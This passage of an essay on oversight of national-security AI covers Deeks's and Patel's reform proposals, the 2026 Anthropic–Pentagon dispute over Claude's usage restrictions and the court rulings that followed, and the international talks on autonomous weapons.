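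By early December Congress had not agreed on a final bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. That month the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), which called for robust safeguards in the final act. On December 4, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the final package could appear within days. None of these safeguards is law until Congress passes the package and the president signs it.

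### Reforms inside the executive branch

Deeks wants the executive to review high-risk AI across agencies whether or not Congress acts. The executive could copy the procedures that the Obama and Biden administrations set up for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations. But a new president can abandon a predecessor's procedures, which is one reason to prefer a statute.

Deeks would also involve lawyers before engineers build a system. The lawyers could explain which laws apply and what kinds of output would help officials follow them. They could also advise against using certain data, or against using machine learning for the task at all. She doubts that this usually happens now, partly because agencies buy so many tools from private companies. Lawyers who arrive after the purchase are left on "cleanup duty". When an agency buys an existing tool, the contract may be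 its lawyers' best chance to demand records of the training data and access to the tool's logs.

Deeks also proposes "radical transparency". Like the "strategic transparency" in her 2018 article, it would have the military explain its use of AI to the public, perhaps including how it trains staff not to defer too readily to a machine. Patel thinks such explanations could be valuable or boilerplate, depending on their detail, and she is not optimistic because the agencies tend to be secretive. Patel would also ask for them from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, whose social media monitoring and facial recognition directly affect Americans' rights.

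Deeks's own example of transparency, the 2023 directive, gives some support to Patel's doubts, because the public can read it without learning how much human judgment a strike requires. It requires commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Patel points out, it gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides, and it doesn't address who would be accountable for damage that violates the laws of war.

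Patel therefore wants more specific disclosures. A National Security Memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024 requires agencies to inventory their AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety every year, but not to publish the inventory. Patel suggests that agencies review it for declassification or publish an unclassified summary, voluntarily or because Congress requires it. Homeland Security and the FBI already publish similar information about some of their other AI systems. An inventory would suit a targeting system in constant use better than a notice of deployment, because the system would be listed every year. Patel described the memorandum as a current requirement in July 2025, but a president can revoke a memorandum without Congress's approval.

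The same memorandum assigns much of the oversight of AI to agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices, which have historically lacked the access and resources they need. Patel would have Congress require these offices by law, set minimum staffing levels, perhaps link their budgets to an agency's spending on AI, and make their staff answerable to congressional committees. Chief AI officers could also help, but they are supposed to both promote AI and police it. Patel considers splitting the job, though she sees a risk that whoever polices AI would be shut out of important decisions.

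Deeks also suggests an expert oversight board, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch whose members can see classified information. Patel calls this kind of oversight critical. The existing board has examined facial recognition at airports, but she thinks it would need a much broader mission and more resources to cover national security AI. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum. A new board with the same legal protections could lose its members the same way.

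### What judges could ask

Deeks has modest hopes for the courts. One is that judges in ordinary cases will push developers toward explainable systems. If the Social Security Administration couldn't tell a judge why its algorithm made a recommendation, the judge could refuse to accept that. She also hopes public rulings will influence secret programs. A decision about facial recognition and the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, might make officials reconsider a classified use of the same technology.

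Her third hope is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. When the government wants to monitor a particular person, it has to show the court probable cause. If its evidence comes from an AI tool, the judges can ask for more information, and Deeks expects them to request the tool's training data, parameters and error rates. She thinks they know enough about surveillance to do this without being technical experts. Patel isn't sure that they would ask, and suggests that Congress require the government to include this information in its applications. The error rates would be the most useful part, and a list of parameters would mean little to anyone.

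Patel also proposes that the court examine and regulate the use of AI when it periodically reviews the rules for surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 allows the government to monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their communications with people in the United States. In 2024 the government targeted nearly 300,000 people this way, with no individual court orders.

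This arrangement could suit software in constant use better than the covert action model. The judges might approve rules for how a tool selects messages for analysts to read, then check its record of errors at the next review and change the rules if necessary. They would not need notice of each selection.

Congress already requires the executive to review the court's most significant opinions for declassification, and Patel would apply this requirement to key opinions on AI. Even with parts blacked out, the opinions released so far have shown the public how certain surveillance programs operate and whether agencies obeyed the court's orders.

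## Companies, allies, states and treaties as outside checks

Most of these reforms depend on Congress or the president, who may not want them while both parties see AI as a race with China. *Frictionless Government*, an earlier paper by Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr about foreign policy that meets too little opposition, uses China as its starting example. Deeks therefore looks for opposition from her nontraditional checks: technology companies, foreign allies, and states and localities.

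Before her work on AI, Deeks argued in *Checks and Balances from Abroad* that people who thought the president was "unfettered" in national security had overlooked checks from foreign leaders, corporations, litigants and other countries' intelligence services.

### What outsiders know and what they can withhold

In 2020, Deeks wrote about companies such as Google, Microsoft and the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, which exchange details of cyberattacks with officials. If a company's own evidence points to a different culprit from the one the government suspects, it can say so before the government retaliates. The government can't simply switch to a competitor, because the attack is on that company's network. Companies have also gone to court to contest government secrecy.

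A company that sells an AI model is in a weaker position to check how an agency uses it. The company knows how it trained and tested the model, which government lawyers would also like to know. But it may not see what the agency does with the model, and the agency can buy another one. Deeks hopes that whistleblowers inside AI companies will report abuses, but they may not learn of them.

Deeks concedes that contractors can "exacerbate" the double black box. They might be careless or untruthful about their training data, overstate a system's reliability, accidentally build in biases, or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government. Patel doubts that AI companies will check the agencies at all, because they have promoted their products as a national security necessity and warned that regulation would hamper innovation.

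The United States shares some of its secrets with allies. Deeks mentions NATO, the Five Eyes (an intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and AUKUS (a defense pact with Australia and Britain). Military allies need to understand each other's systems, so an ally could ask how an American targeting tool performed in tests before its forces relied on it. Allies don't always accept American intelligence judgments. The first Trump administration spent more than a year urging them to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, but several resisted.

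Pressure from allies is Deeks's main answer to the problem of China. She told Rozenshtein that even if Washington agrees on moving as fast as possible, some allies may stay cautious, partly for legal reasons, and the United States may slow down to keep their cooperation. She also thinks foreign buyers may prefer well-tested American systems to more aggressive Chinese ones, although she wondered whether this was too optimistic. An ally can refuse to join an operation, but the United States may go ahead alone. Governments that depend on American intelligence have reason not to complain, and they have little stake in how US agencies treat Americans.

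States and cities have a stake in federal national security activity because they control election machinery and some critical infrastructure. Their police may also know more than federal agents about a local terrorist threat. Some states and cities have challenged federal counterterrorism programs. New York and Los Angeles have set up their own cyber centers, which could give them the expertise to question what federal officials tell them. But Deeks found few public examples of states contesting secret federal activity on elections or cyberattacks, and states would rarely learn anything about a targeting system that the military uses abroad.

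The public has some indirect influence because companies that supply the Pentagon also sell AI to ordinary customers. Deeks said that if AGI arrived, people would need to vote "with their feet and their voices". Customers can vote with their feet by switching chatbots. According to Patel, the book describes two cases in which public pushback led agencies to change their plans. But people can only push back against programs they have heard of.

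### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested these ideas in 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

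In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

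Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phaseout for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. His formal designation a few days later was narrower, excluding Anthropic only from contracts involving national security systems. Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the bombing of Iran began within hours of Hegseth's announcement, with the help of Anthropic's tools. OpenAI soon announced its own deal with the Pentagon and claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic had sought, and more. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater."

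Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He had a point about legitimacy, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, also raised reliability, saying the Pentagon would be relying on a black box that a hostile company controlled and might disable or alter during a war. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said that officials would need to call them in real time for an exception to either rule, and an executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it.

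Anthropic answered that it had no way to interfere. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts, and the Pentagon tests every new model before using it. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company argued that the government was punishing it for its views. By August the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

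The remaining issue was the contract. A commander has good reason to avoid a supplier whose terms might forbid a lawful action in the middle of a battle. But the Pentagon could have solved this problem by buying from another supplier, and nobody disputed its right to do so.

Hegseth had used two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts, and the courts reached different conclusions. On August 27, Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson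 dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its restrictions.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree because they have reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so one designation of Anthropic remained struck down and the other upheld.

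Rozenshtein, who now works at Anthropic, filed a brief supporting the company in March 2026, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. He interviewed Deeks in July 2025, before the dispute began. Deeks does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute.

### What Anthropic could reveal, delay and prevent

The dispute revealed a lot about the Pentagon's contracts but very little about its operations. The public learned that Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and the lawsuit made months of private emails public. But since Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, it couldn't have told anyone whether Claude had helped to choose a particular target in Iran. By contrast, a cybersecurity company that spots a foreign intrusion knows much more about the operation it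 is helping with.

Deeks counts private objection as an advantage over leaking. Anthropic objected in private for months and still lost the argument. Once the disagreement was in the news, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason to treat it as a security risk.

Anthropic had some power to delay the Pentagon. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, which suggests that it couldn't stop using the model immediately. On March 4, after the formal designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. But Hegseth had told the company that he had plenty of other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's announcement came within hours of the break. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic's refusal delayed a military operation.

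Anthropic had even less power to prevent uses it objected to. At most, it kept its own model out of two uses, and it relied on the contract to do so because it couldn't detect a violation. It had no say over what the Pentagon did with a competitor's model. The Senate committee's proposed bans on autonomous lethal force and domestic monitoring would apply whichever company supplied the software. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), Brianna Rosen of Oxford called the dispute a failure of governance. That seems right, because a company and a defense secretary were using a contract negotiation to settle questions that Congress had left open.

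Patel didn't anticipate that a company would refuse, but she was mostly right about how much companies could restrain the government. Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, whose products lawyers at Blank Rome are telling contractors to consider dropping entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Other companies will notice this, but some pressure may come from their staff instead, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

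Deeks had hoped that opaque AI would make judges demand better explanations from the government, but at the Washington hearing in May, two judges treated AI's unpredictability as a reason to leave Hegseth's decision alone. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, which is also true of the models the Pentagon has kept.

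### Why AI is harder to limit than nuclear weapons

International agreements could rule out some uses of AI in advance, leaving Congress and government lawyers with less to oversee. Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, expects rules for AI to develop more like those for hostile cyber operations than those for nuclear weapons. Supporters of AI agreements often argue that today's rivals should be able to limit AI because the United States and the Soviet Union were able to limit their nuclear missiles, a comparison Deeks rejects.

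Nuclear weapons are easier to limit by treaty than AI. Governments build nuclear weapons, which are hard to make and have little civilian use, while private companies build much of the world's AI, and the same system may serve a hospital or an army. Compliance is also harder to check with AI. An inspector who finds 200 missiles where a treaty allows 150 has found a violation, but counting drones may not show whether they wait for human approval or attack on their own, because that depends on their software. The owner will want to keep the software secret and could change it as soon as the inspector leaves.

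Deeks also blames distrust among the countries that have these tools or want them, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Israel, Iran and North Korea. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since the United States and the Soviet Union reached arms agreements during the Cold War despite distrusting each other. They could check each other's missiles, so their agreements required less trust.

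In the cyber model, countries broadly agree that existing international law applies but disagree about how it applies. Deeks expects large groups of countries to adopt vague, nonbinding norms, and small coalitions such as NATO or the Five Eyes to write more specific ones about testing, verification and approval by senior officials. She also expects governments to announce their own policies and to use sanctions, criminal prosecution, espionage and covert action against rivals that misuse AI.

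Deeks expects the small coalitions to work in private, so the public might never read the most detailed rules. Espionage and covert action would also give Congress more secret operations to oversee.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Patel thinks Deeks is probably right to be skeptical about a global agreement, but points out that international norms often take decades of negotiation and pressure. The UN General Assembly approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights 18 years after it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the covenant took another 10 years to come into force. In Patel's view, campaigners against "killer robots" and diplomats at AI summits are doing similar slow work now, despite firm American opposition to a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

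The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group settled on a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed negotiating a new protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador suggested a 2028 deadline instead. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) cites a resolution that 163 countries voted for on October 29 as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons.

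The treaty's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Midway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference couldn't agree to start negotiating them. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

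Deeks's forecast has held up so far, though the draft gives Patel's campaigners something to build on. But the covenant in her example took 28 years, while the US military went from first using Maven's algorithms to 1,000 targets in a day in just over eight. A treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator also wouldn't cover Maven as long as a person approves each strike.
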